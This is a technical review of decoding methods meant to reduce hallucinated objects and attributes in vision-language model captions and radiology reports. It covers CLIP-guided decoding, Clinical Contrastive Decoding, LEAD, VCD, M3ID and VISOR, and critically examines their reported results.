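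*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) describes a method that cuts the caption short instead of choosing between alternative sentences. The model writes a full caption, and the method always keeps the first sentence. It then compares the average log-probability of each later sentence given the real image and given a blank input. It deletes the first sentence for which the image makes too little difference, along with everything after it. With LLaVA-1.5, this halved the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image, from 21.9 to 10.9 per cent, but the share of object mentions that were false fell only from 7.1 to 5.8 per cent. Much of the improvement probably comes from the captions being shorter. One doubtful adjective in the second sentence of a product description can make the method delete everything after the first sentence.

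Sampling whole sentences is also slow. XFBoost can look up its multipliers in a table prepared in advance, while CLIP-Guided Decoding generates several times as much text as it returns. Deng and colleagues timed LLaVA-1.5 on one graphics card:

| Setting | Captions with an absent object | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.7% | 3.8 |
| N = 1, M = 3 | 37.7% | 7.1 |
| N = 1, M = 5 | 34.5% | 10.2 |
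| N = 3, M = 3 | 29.7% | 19.1 |
| N = 3, M = 5 | 28.4% | 29.8 |

The fastest setting achieves almost half the improvement of the default and takes about twice as long as greedy decoding. A shop with a million products might reasonably choose it.

### Later tests

*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) includes a rerun of the original CLIP-Guided Decoding code on LLaVA-1.5. The share of MS-COCO captions that mention an object not in the image fell from 48.9 to 37.5 per cent, while recall of real objects fell from 81.3 to 80.1 per cent. The gain is somewhat smaller than in the original paper, but the method still works on this model without much loss of detail.

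Newer captioning models benefit less. *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension* (2024) tests a similar method that generates six candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity. For variety, one candidate uses greedy decoding and the other five use different temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The share of captions with an absent object fell from 32.4 to 28.4 per cent for LLaVA-Next, from 35.0 to 29.4 for LLaVA-OneVision and from 30.8 to 27.3 for Qwen2-VL. That is a reduction of 11 to 16 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 in the most similar setting above (N = 1, M = 5). On a separate set of images, all three models mentioned slightly more of the real objects than with greedy decoding, so the captions didn't improve by leaving things out. These scores again concern objects, and stronger models would be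 expected to benefit less if their remaining errors are mostly details that CLIP can't judge.

The method did badly on models that write out their reasoning before answering. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, tested it on three such models and five question-answering benchmarks, and accuracy fell in every case. Kimi-VL's accuracy on SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, dropped from 66 to 44 per cent. Answers also took between 3.6 and 7.2 times as long. Accuracy probably fell because a step in a calculation doesn't describe the picture, so its CLIP similarity doesn't indicate whether it is correct. For reasoning models, applying the method only to the final description would make more sense.

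## Clinical Contrastive Decoding: steering X-ray reports with a classifier's confidence

CLIP is a general-purpose scorer and often misses fine details. For some kinds of image, such as chest X-rays, researchers have already trained classifiers to recognise the details that matter. Clinical Contrastive Decoding (*CCD*; Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a classifier to guide models that write radiology reports. Like XFBoost, it adjusts the probabilities of individual words, but the size of the adjustment depends on the classifier's confidence instead of being fixed.

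### Two uses of the same scores

The classifier is a DenseNet, a type of neural network for images. It scores each of 14 findings, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), between 0 and 1. The method uses these scores in two ways.

The findings that score above 0.5 go into a line added to the prompt, such as "Attention to the following clinical instructions: Atelectasis, Cardiomegaly". At every step, the report model computes the next token's probabilities once with this line and once without it. The decoder then takes a weighted average of the log-probabilities:

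$$z(w) = (1-\alpha)\log p(w) + \alpha \log p_c(w)$$

Here $p$ comes from the ordinary prompt and $p_c$ from the prompt with the findings. The default α is 0.5, which gives both prompts equal weight.

Zhang and colleagues don't rely on the longer prompt alone, because radiology models tend to follow their prompts too readily. They showed this by adding parts of the original medical report to the prompt of LLaVA-Med, a biomedical vision-language model. Adding the "comparison" section, which often refers to earlier X-rays that the model isn't given, lowered its RadGraph-F1 from 7.59 to 5.88. This score, out of 100, measures how closely the clinical terms in a generated report, and the relations between them, match those in the radiologist's report.

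The word "contrastive" in the method's name is a little misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) explains that contrastive decoding normally runs the model a second time on a damaged image or a misleading prompt, then subtracts the resulting logits to cancel the language prior. Clinical Contrastive Decoding instead gives the second run more information and averages the logits from the two runs.

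The other use of the scores is a direct change to the logits. For a finding with score $s$, the bias is the log-odds of the score, clipped so that it can't go beyond log γ in either direction:

$$b = \text{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{s}{1-s},\; -\log\gamma,\; \log\gamma\right)$$

The decoder takes a weighted average of the logits with and without this bias, with weight β on the biased version. With plain greedy decoding, this is the same as adding β times the bias to the logit. Adding a number to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e to the power of that number. With the default settings of β = 0.5 and γ = 10, the multipliers are as follows:

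| Classifier score | Log-odds | After clipping | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −2.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −2.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 3.2 |

A score of 0.51 therefore has almost no effect. Clipping limits how much a very confident classifier can suppress a word, so the report model can still write the word if it otherwise gives it a high enough probability. Without clipping, a score of 0.001 would multiply the word's odds by 0.03.

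Suppose the report so far is "There is a small left". The classifier scores pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) at 0.9 and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) at 0.05, so only pleural effusion goes into the prompt. The third candidate, "apical", means at the top of the lung and isn't a finding. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented.

| Candidate | Ordinary prompt | Findings in prompt | Averaged | With bias |
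|---|---|---|---|---|
| effusion | 30% | 60% | 45% | 81% |
| pneumothorax | 50% | 20% | 34% | 6% |
| apical | 20% | 20% | 21% | 13% |

Averaging alone puts "effusion" first, and the bias gives it a wide lead. But "apical" often comes before "pneumothorax". If the decoder samples "apical", the penalty on "pneumothorax" comes too late, as it did for "nylon" after "water-resistant".

### What the log-odds measure

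Zhang and colleagues tested γ values of 2, 5 and 10, which they take from medical diagnosis, where doctors commonly read likelihood ratios of this size as weak, moderate and strong evidence. A likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change the odds of a disease. The log-odds of a classifier's score differ from this because the score also reflects how common the finding is.

For example, suppose 5 per cent of X-rays show a certain finding, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.3 for one patient. The odds have risen about eightfold, from 1:19 to 3:7, which is fairly strong evidence for the finding. But 0.3 is below 0.5, so the decoder multiplies the odds of the finding's name by 0.65. The report model has probably learned from its training reports that the finding is rare, so the rule counts the rarity twice.

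Dividing the classifier's odds by the finding's usual odds would correct this. The problem may be smaller in practice, since Zhang and colleagues mention adjusting the scores around the 0.5 threshold, though they don't explain how in detail.

### Which tokens get the bias

The bias cannot be the same for every token, although the paper describes it as "uniformly added to the token logits". Softmax would cancel a uniform bias, so changing γ, which affects only the size of the bias, would have no effect. In the experiments, changing γ changed the results.

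The bias must therefore apply to selected tokens, presumably those in the names of the findings. *CCD*'s code documentation supports this, since it calls the step "direct token biasing" and describes a higher β as a "stronger push toward clinical terminology". But neither the paper nor the documentation lists the tokens, so anyone reimplementing the method would need to get the list from the code.

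The choice matters because models usually split long medical terms into pieces. If the first piece of "cardiomegaly" is "card", a bias on that piece also affects "cardiac" and "cardiomediastinal", which appear in reports on healthy hearts. Biasing only the later pieces avoids this but comes too late, as with "polyester".

Findings also have several names. "Enlargement of the cardiac silhouette" means much the same as "cardiomegaly", so penalising only "cardiomegaly" would still let the model make the same false claim in other words.

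Negation is an even bigger problem here than in product descriptions, because radiology reports routinely list what the X-ray doesn't show. *LEAD* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a reference report that contains the sentences "No focal opacity. No effusion. No pneumothorax." The formula for the bias doesn't depend on the preceding words, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe any special treatment for "no".

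If there is none, the rule can make a correct report worse. For the same patient, who has an effusion but no pneumothorax, the model might write "No" and then give "pneumothorax" a probability of 60 per cent, "acute" 30 and "effusion" 10 (these numbers are also invented). The bias lowers "pneumothorax" to 24 per cent and raises "effusion" to 38. This makes the false statement "No effusion" nearly four times as likely, although the classifier was right about both findings.

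The added line in the prompt is less vulnerable to this problem. It states that there is an effusion, which can help the model both avoid "No effusion" and write "small left effusion".

### Results on MAIRA-2

The main tests use MAIRA-2, an open report-writing model, on 2,461 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. The model received one frontal image per case. Zhang and colleagues also removed each half of the method in turn, which makes it possible to see what the token bias does on its own:

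| Measure | MAIRA-2 | Prompt only | Bias only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 19.57 | 20.73 | 18.22 | 20.70 |
| BLEU-4 | 1.61 | 1.96 | 1.26 | 2.10 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 16.23 | 18.78 | 16.71 | 19.01 |
| CheXbert-F1, 5 findings | 16.14 | 21.02 | 19.02 | 27.05 |
| CheXbert-F1, 14 findings | 10.57 | 11.47 | 12.06 | 16.02 |

CheXbert-F1 uses an automatic labeller to extract findings from the generated report and the radiologist's report, then compares the two sets. The five-finding version covers atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), oedema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

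The full method clearly improved the reports by these measures, but most of the gain in RadGraph-F1 came from the prompt. The bias alone raised five-finding CheXbert-F1 by almost three points but lowered ROUGE-L by more than one point and BLEU-4 by about a fifth. This may be partly because the bias penalises negations. If the model leaves out a correct "No pneumothorax", its report shares fewer words with the reference, but a score that counts only findings marked as present doesn't change.

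The bias added six points to five-finding CheXbert-F1 when combined with the prompt, but three without it. Greedy decoding probably explains the difference, because it always picks the most likely word. Tripling the odds of a very unlikely word rarely makes it the most likely one, but the prompt can raise the right finding's probability enough for the bias to do so.

Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the obvious alternative, which is to put the findings in the prompt and use the model's output without averaging or bias. When they relied entirely on the longer prompt (α = 1) but kept the bias, five-finding CheXbert-F1 rose to 33.54, from 27.05 at the default setting. RadGraph-F1 fell slightly, to 18.45. So averaging the two prompts seems to have made the model worse at naming the right findings.

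It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from fewer false findings. Zhang and colleagues designed the prompt to reduce omissions and the bias to reduce false claims, but F1 combines both kinds of error, and the paper doesn't report them separately. If a model's reports mention very few findings, mentioning more can raise F1 a lot, even if the number of false claims stays the same.

Poor reports can also get a high CheXbert-F1. The paper compares its method with eleven others that need no training. One of them, VISTA, changes the model's internal activations. Its CheXbert-F1 on the five findings was 26.28, almost the same as Clinical Contrastive Decoding's, but its RadGraph-F1 of 6.43 and ROUGE-L of 10.98 were far below those of unmodified MAIRA-2.

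### Stronger models gain less

MAIRA-2's starting score of 16.14 on the five findings is surprisingly low. Two other report-writing models, LLaVA-Rad and Libra, started at 58.21 and 59.46 on the same test. This may be because MAIRA-2 was designed to use clinical notes and earlier reports, which Zhang and colleagues withheld from it.

The stronger models improved much less. LLaVA-Rad's five-finding score rose by 0.01 and Libra's by 0.56, as one would expect if these models already recognise most of what the classifier does. MAIRA-2's improvement of two-thirds is therefore weak evidence of how much the method would help a model that already writes good reports.

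The method did change other aspects of their reports. Libra's RadGraph-F1 rose from 20.46 to 22.65. On IU-Xray, another public dataset, LLaVA-Rad's rose from 22.42 to 31.73, although its five-finding score barely changed. RadGraph-F1 also covers anatomy and how findings relate to it, so the reports may have improved in areas that the five-finding score leaves out.

Results for LLaVA-Med were mixed. On MIMIC-CXR, its five-finding score rose from 25.78 to 42.30, but ROUGE-L fell from 15.60 to 15.00 and BLEU-4 from 0.95 to 0.65. On IU-Xray, the five-finding score rose from 7.71 to 18.75, but a score for describing changes over time, with words such as "worsened" or "stable", fell from 60.23 to 49.00. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings for every model, so LLaVA-Med might do better with weaker guidance.

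### How strong the bias should be

Zhang and colleagues varied β and γ separately, using MAIRA-2 with α fixed at 0.5 in every test. The bias can multiply a word's odds by at most $\gamma^\beta$, so the results for both settings fit on one scale.

| β | γ | Largest multiplier | ROUGE-L | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert-F1, 5 findings | CheXbert-F1, 14 findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 20.73 | 18.78 | 21.02 | 11.47 |
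| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 20.70 | 18.85 | 22.20 | 12.45 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1.8 | 20.72 | 18.83 | 22.68 | 12.69 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.2 | 20.71 | 18.98 | 25.52 | 14.52 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.2 | 20.70 | 19.01 | 27.05 | 16.02 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 5.6 | 20.51 | 18.97 | 28.42 | 17.95 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 19.85 | 18.64 | 28.15 | 19.65 |
| 0.5 | none | no limit | 20.35 | 18.85 | 26.21 | 16.35 |

With multipliers up to about three, the reports named the findings more accurately and overlapped with the reference almost as much as before. Above that, the overlap, measured by ROUGE-L, began to fall. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to wordiness, because a strong bias also favours findings the model has already mentioned correctly and keeps it writing about them.

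Removing the clipping lowered the five-finding score by 0.84 points and ROUGE-L by 0.35. These losses are small, so clipping seems to help only a little, at least with this classifier.

None of these measures isolates fluency, and Zhang and colleagues report neither perplexity nor human ratings of the writing.

### Random scores instead of a classifier

To test the effect of unreliable guidance, Zhang and colleagues replaced the classifier's scores with random numbers and changed nothing else. The last column shows how much of the method's gain over plain MAIRA-2 remained.

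| Measure | MAIRA-2 | Random scores | Real classifier | Share of gain with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 49.56 | 51.57 | 51.62 | 98% |
| ROUGE-L | 19.57 | 20.04 | 20.70 | 42% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 16.23 | 16.51 | 19.01 | 10% |
| CheXbert-F1, 5 findings | 16.14 | 16.46 | 27.05 | 3% |

BERTScore compares the meaning of two texts using the internal vectors of a language model. It rose almost as much with random findings as with real ones, so the improvement isn't evidence that the reports became more accurate. A list of medical terms in the prompt probably makes the output sound more like a typical report, whether or not the terms fit the X-ray.

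The clinical measures, in contrast, improved substantially only with the real classifier. This is good evidence that the gains depend on the information in its scores, and not just on a longer prompt or a general push towards medical words.

The results don't justify Zhang and colleagues' further conclusion that the method "gracefully" falls back to the model's normal behaviour when the guidance is bad. The averages were similar, but random guidance could have corrected some reports and introduced false findings into others. MAIRA-2's scores on the findings were also so low that they had little room to fall. Libra, which scored 59.46, would have been a better model for this test.

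Random errors are also less harmful than errors the classifier and the report model share, such as mistaking a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung.

A better classifier helped only slightly. Replacing the DenseNet with MedSigLIP, a CLIP-style medical model, raised RadGraph-F1 from 19.01 to 19.32 and five-finding CheXbert-F1 from 27.05 to 27.42.

### Answering questions about X-rays

Zhang and colleagues also used LLaVA-Med to answer 78,124 questions about chest X-rays. Overall F1 rose from 41.49 to 45.11 and recall from 26.17 to 29.12 per cent. F1 fell slightly on two of the six question types, from 10.73 to 10.23 for the location of a finding and from 10.64 to 10.14 for its type.

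These losses are unsurprising, because the classifier's 14 categories contain little information about where a finding is or what form it takes. Some of the answers were vague rather than strictly wrong. For one location question, the expected answer was "hemithorax" (one side of the chest), and the guided model wrote "on the right side of the chest X-ray". When Zhang and colleagues reduced α to 0.3, it wrote "in the right hemithorax".

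The overall gain can't show that the model hallucinated less, because the scoring only checks whether the expected terms appear in the answer and doesn't penalise false positives. Precision is therefore always 100 per cent, and F1 is recall on a different scale. A model that answered every question with a list of all possible findings would score very well. Guidance that encourages the model to name findings has an advantage on such a test, even when some of those findings are false.

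### Cost and missing evidence

Clinical Contrastive Decoding takes about 1.45 times as long as greedy decoding, but much less time than generating several candidates for every sentence. It needs a suitable classifier but no further training.

No radiologists rated the reports. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend expert review as a next step. Automatic measures are a weak substitute because they don't reflect how much harm an error could cause. For example, missing a large pneumothorax can be far more dangerous than missing a slightly enlarged heart, but CheXbert-F1 doesn't account for the difference.

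Most of the evidence also comes from a single hospital, the source of the data for both MIMIC-CXR and the question-answering test. On IU-Xray, MAIRA-2's RadGraph-F1 rose from 16.52 to 21.12, so the method can work on other data. The gain on the third dataset, CheXpert Plus, was much smaller, from 14.27 to 14.89, but that test used only 72 images.

### LEAD: building the classifier into the model

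LEAD, short for Layer-wise Expert-aligned Decoding, gives the report model the classifier's information before the model computes word probabilities. Yang and colleagues start from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, and add 14 small classifiers, one for each finding. LEAD uses the classifiers' internal features, which contain more detail than the final scores. It multiplies each classifier's features by that classifier's confidence and combines the results into one vector.

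Each layer of the language model then adds some of this information to its representation $h$ of the current token:

$$h' = h + a\,W(g \odot m)$$

Here $m$ is the classifiers' vector, adapted to the layer and the token. The gate $g$ contains values between 0 and 1 that control how much of each part of $m$ gets through, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The matrix $W$ and the scale $a$ are learned in training.

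This design could avoid the problem with negation. The added vector describes the X-ray and isn't tied to a particular word, so the model can learn to write "no" before a finding that the classifiers consider absent. It can also learn to close the gate for words unrelated to findings. However, Yang and colleagues didn't test negation separately.

They ran the comparison missing from the *CCD* paper by giving Qwen3-VL the classifier's findings in the prompt during both training and use. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on 11,562 test reports from CheXpert Plus, with scores from 0 to 1. F1 is the unweighted average over the 14 findings. GREEN compares the generated findings with those in the reference and accounts for clinically significant errors.

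| Version | ROUGE-L | F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, trained on X-ray reports | 0.259 | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| With findings in the prompt | 0.272 | 0.291 | 0.218 |
| LEAD | 0.275 | 0.346 | 0.235 |

LEAD raised F1 about four times as much as the prompt did. The gate was important, since adding the features without it gave an F1 of only 0.279.

But the large gain appeared only in the biggest model. F1 rose from 0.236 to 0.242 for the 2-billion-parameter version and from 0.248 to 0.260 for the 4-billion one, and neither increase was statistically significant. Larger models may make better use of the classifiers' features, though repeated training runs would make this explanation more convincing.

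The published results don't show whether LEAD works better than Clinical Contrastive Decoding, because the two teams used different models and test sets. LEAD is harder to adopt. Yang and colleagues trained it on 40,463 reports for CheXpert Plus alone, and the training updated the image encoder and parts of the language model as well as the new components. A hospital that already has a report-writing model could add Clinical Contrastive Decoding without any such training, as long as it has access to the model's logits.

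## VISOR: testing whether attribute errors come from language habits or from vision

XFBoost, Clinical Contrastive Decoding and LEAD depend on extra classifiers that identify attributes in the image. Other methods need neither classifiers nor a list of attributes. They run the captioning model twice, once with the photo and once with a degraded photo or none at all, and subtract the second set of scores from the first. The subtraction is meant to cancel the language prior and keep what the model got from the image.

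Penalising words can only work on errors that come from the language prior. In August 2026, Zhang, Zhan and Wang tested whether false attributes come from that prior, using a set of measurements and remedies they call VISOR, and concluded that most don't. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks, but the evidence about materials matters for any method that penalises words.

### Subtracting the language prior

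Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the best-known version, VCD. They add random noise to the photo and compute each token's logit with both the clear and the noisy version:

$$z_{\text{VCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z(w \mid \text{clear photo}) - \alpha\,z(w \mid \text{noisy photo})$$

The default α is 1. VCD also discards every token whose probability given the clear photo is less than a tenth of the most likely token's, because subtraction can otherwise promote words that make no sense in the sentence.

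Their example is a photo of a black banana. As they added noise to the photo, the model gave "black" a lower probability and gave "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas, higher ones. Subtracting the noisy photo's logits from the original's therefore favours "black".

The next table compares this with a cardboard box that a model mistakes for paper. The logits are invented, and the true and false words start with the same logits in both photos.

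| Photo | Word | Logit, clear | Logit, noisy | Logit after VCD | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black banana | black | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 38% | 82% |
| Black banana | yellow | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 62% | 18% |
| Cardboard box | cardboard | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 38% | 18% |
| Cardboard box | paper | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 62% | 82% |

VCD corrects the error about the banana but makes the one about the box worse. With α = 1, a false word loses its lead only if its lead in the noisy photo is more than twice its lead in the original. "Yellow" meets this condition because the model would predict it even without a clear view of the banana. The model got "paper" from the image, so the noise hides whatever caused the error, and the word keeps its lead.

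M3ID, the method of Favero and colleagues, removes the photo completely and strengthens the correction as the text gets longer. The score of a token at position $t$ is

$$\log p(w \mid \text{photo}) + (e^{\lambda t} - 1)\,\bigl[\log p(w \mid \text{photo}) - \log p(w \mid \text{no photo})\bigr]$$

The growing weight reflects their finding that the image has less influence on later words. With their preferred λ of 0.02, it is 0.2 at the tenth token, 1.0 at the 35th and 6.4 at the 100th. (Their appendix repeats the formula with the sign of the correction reversed, which would strengthen the language prior instead.)

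M3ID skips the correction whenever a token already has a probability above a threshold, which is 30 per cent in its best captioning setting. This protects words such as "of", which are predictable even without the photo. It would also leave high-probability mistakes uncorrected, such as "yellow", which has a probability of 62 per cent in the table.

### When the correction is too strong

Favero and colleagues varied λ while captioning MS-COCO photos with a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. The first row is the model's ordinary output.

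| λ | Weight at token 50 | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among all mentions | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 17.8% | 8.0% | 53.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 17.4% | 7.3% | 53.7% |
| 0.02 | 1.7 | 13.6% | 5.8% | 55.0% |
| 0.03 | 3.5 | 14.7% | 6.2% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 16.3% | 7.2% | 45.5% |

A moderate correction reduced hallucination without losing real objects. At λ = 0.1, most of the benefit was gone and the captions left out many more things that were in the picture. These omissions occur because the correction lowers the probability of words that are easy to guess from the text alone, even when they are correct. In one photo, a man holds a dog on a leash, but the heavily corrected caption doesn't mention him, because a person is easy to guess once the text contains a dog on a leash. The correction should also make an attribute such as "yellow"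 less likely for an ordinary yellow banana.

The correction can make a caption incoherent. Favero and colleagues raised the threshold to 100 per cent, so that the correction applied at practically every step, and captioned a photo of a hot dog on a red table. The caption began sensibly but soon included "laid over bright stried yards Kontrola Conference Red pl attached signs". With a stronger correction, it also contained Cyrillic characters and a Swedish word. At their recommended settings, the caption was fluent and mentioned only the hot dog, a drink and the red surface under them.

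Even at moderate settings, longer captions lose some detail. When Favero and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions, M3ID lowered the share that mentioned an absent object from 35.6 to 28.8 per cent, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 71.1 to 67.4 per cent. Running the model twice at every step also takes extra time. *ClearSight* (2025) lists this delay and lost coherence as the main drawbacks of VCD.

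### Whether subtraction removes false claims

Leng and colleagues reported large gains for VCD, mostly on questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that VCD could improve accuracy by making the model answer "yes" more often. Half of the correct answers in this test are "yes". On one set of questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" only 39.2 per cent of the time. VCD increased that to 46.4 per cent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On another set, the model already answered "yes" too often, 54.0 per cent of the time. VCD increased that to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

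The noisy photo causes this shift. When little is visible in the photo, the model tends to answer "no", and subtracting that tendency produces more "yes" answers whether or not the object is there. Yin and colleagues got similar gains just by telling the model to answer "yes" if possible.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* adds a more direct test. Among LLaVA-1.5's false "yes" answers about objects, VCD moved 96.5 per cent further towards "yes". The same paper separates the subtraction from the rule that discards unlikely tokens. The figures are the percentage of MS-COCO captions that mention an absent object:

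| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Discarding unlikely tokens, no subtraction | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD did worse than its safeguard used alone, and greedy decoding did best on every model. Since Leng and colleagues compared VCD with sampling, much of their gain may have come from avoiding unlikely tokens. The same may be true of their only separate result for colour, where VCD raised three models' scores on yes/no questions by 2, 9 and 26 points out of 200.

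The evidence for M3ID is somewhat better, though it wasn't part of that comparison. At λ = 0.001, where its correction is almost absent, 17.4 per cent of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 13.6 per cent at λ = 0.02. The correction itself seems to have helped. But all of these caption results concern objects rather than attributes.

### Two margins for each question

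Zhang and colleagues tested attributes with questions of the form "Is the jacket leather?". They took the correct answers from VAW, a dataset of everyday photos that records both attributes an object has and attributes it lacks. They tested Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, InternVL3.5 with 4 billion and LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion. Each model answered 3,597 questions whose correct answer was "no" (1,690 about colour, 1,448 about material and 459 about state), which gave 10,791 answers across the three models.

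For every question they computed two margins:

$$m_{\text{image}} = z(\text{yes} \mid \text{photo}) - z(\text{no} \mid \text{photo})$$

$$m_{\text{blank}} = z(\text{yes} \mid \text{grey square}) - z(\text{no} \mid \text{grey square})$$

The blank margin estimates the language prior, because a grey square contains no information about the jacket. VISOR then measures how strongly each margin correlates with false "yes" answers, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

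| Model | Image margin | Blank margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.755 | 0.177 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.760 | 0.066 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.835 | 0.066 |

Zhang and colleagues take the first column as evidence that the visual signal drives the errors. It can't be, because the model answers "yes" exactly when the image margin is positive. If a margin separates the two answers perfectly, its correlation with them depends only on the share $f$ of false "yes" answers:

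$$\rho = \sqrt{3f(1-f)}$$

Across the three attribute types combined, that share was 25.5 per cent for Qwen, 26.0 for InternVL and 36.7 for LLaVA. The formula then gives 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, which match the published correlations exactly. These correlations would have been the same if every error had come from the language prior, because the image margin also includes whatever the model tends to say regardless of the photo.

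The same circularity affects another of their tests. They selected 278 cases in which the blank margin favoured "yes" and the image margin favoured "no", and none produced a false "yes". Requiring the image margin to favour "no" had already ruled that out. The cases show that a photo can overturn the prior, but not how often it fails to.

The second column is evidence that language habits don't cause most false attributes. If they did, a model should lean towards "yes" on the grey square for many of the questions it gets wrong with the photo, but it barely does.

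Across 49 colour words, each word's average blank margin correlated with its false-positive rate at 0.42, so language habits may partly explain which colours a model falsely reports most often. For materials, the correlation was 0.03.

### Colour errors near the threshold

For colour, the image margin usually pointed in the right direction on average, but many answers were close to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the decision rule. The calibrated model answers "yes" only if

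$$m_{\text{image}} - \gamma\, m_{\text{blank}} > 0$$

with the weight γ set in advance. This reduced false positives on colour by between 11 and 17 percentage points. The rates of correct "yes" answers below follow from the published shares of "yes" answers.

| Model | False "yes", ordinary | False "yes", calibrated | Correct "yes", ordinary | Correct "yes", calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.8% | 22.2% | 84% | 72% |
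| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% | 15.4% | 84% | 67% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.2% | 29.8% | 83% | 67% |

The models rejected more false colours, but their rejections of true ones rose by about as much. Overall accuracy rose by one to three points, partly because more of the test questions had the answer "no" than "yes". F1 fell for all three models. Calibration made them more cautious but not much better at telling colours apart. This caution can be useful when a false claim does more harm than an omission.

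Zhang and colleagues argue that calibration's success and VCD's failure point to a misplaced threshold rather than a dominant language prior. But the two methods are more alike than this suggests. Dividing VCD's yes/no margin by $1+\alpha$ gives the calibrated rule with γ = 0.5 and a noisy photo in place of the grey square. Calibration therefore also subtracts a prior, using a different reference image and a weight chosen for the task, so its success on colour fits either explanation.

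Their figures for VCD also conflict. One table gives Qwen's false-positive rate on colour with VCD as 38.0 per cent, and another gives 33.8, the same as without VCD. The higher figure is probably right, because it fits the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers in the same table. VCD didn't reduce the rate in either table, and an increase would match the shift towards "yes" that Yin and colleagues found.

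For material, Zhang and colleagues report that VCD left Qwen's false-positive rate unchanged at 15.7 per cent, but the same check, using the accuracy and share of "yes" answers reported beside it, gives about 21 per cent. If the higher figure is right, VCD did more harm on materials than their comparison shows.

### Materials with a weak or wrong signal

Calibration made no difference to errors about materials on Qwen or InternVL. On LLaVA it cut false positives by 7.2 points, but the share of true materials the model missed rose by 7.1 points.

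Some of the apparent errors came from the labels. Qwen wrongly answered "yes" to steel 45.5 per cent of the time, but 18 of the 20 objects it got wrong were visibly metallic. Without those cases the rate was 4.5 per cent. Nobody can reliably tell steel from other grey metals in a photo, so a stricter test would leave those cases out. The same check didn't change the rates for other words, which were 44.4 per cent for rubber, 41.9 for paper and 26.0 for leather.

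For the words that failed in this way, all three models had a blank margin of zero or below. Without a photo, they favoured "no" or had no preference, and the photo pushed them towards the false "yes". Subtracting a negative margin raises the score for "yes", and subtracting zero leaves it unchanged, so no positive weight can correct the answer, as in the cardboard box example. This is the paper's strongest argument because it depends on the measured sign of the prior rather than on the circular correlation.

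Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of each word's signal by its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of its average image margin divided by the standard deviation. Across 46 material words, this ratio correlated with the false-positive rate at −0.92. Much of that correlation also follows from arithmetic. If the margins on negative questions follow a bell curve with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, about 2 per cent are above zero. If the average is −0.2, 42 per cent are. The ratio still helps identify which words to distrust, but it doesn't explain why their signal is poor.

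Poor vision may not be the full explanation either. In Qwen, the ratio for the worst words fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 at the last of its 36 layers. The high ratio in the middle layers doesn't prove that they recognise the material, because a margin that was almost identical for every photo would also produce a high ratio. But Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal state at layer 28, and using it cut false positives on material by 10.8 points, while missed materials rose by 5.6. So some information about the material had reached the later layers, but the model didn't use it correctly in its answer.

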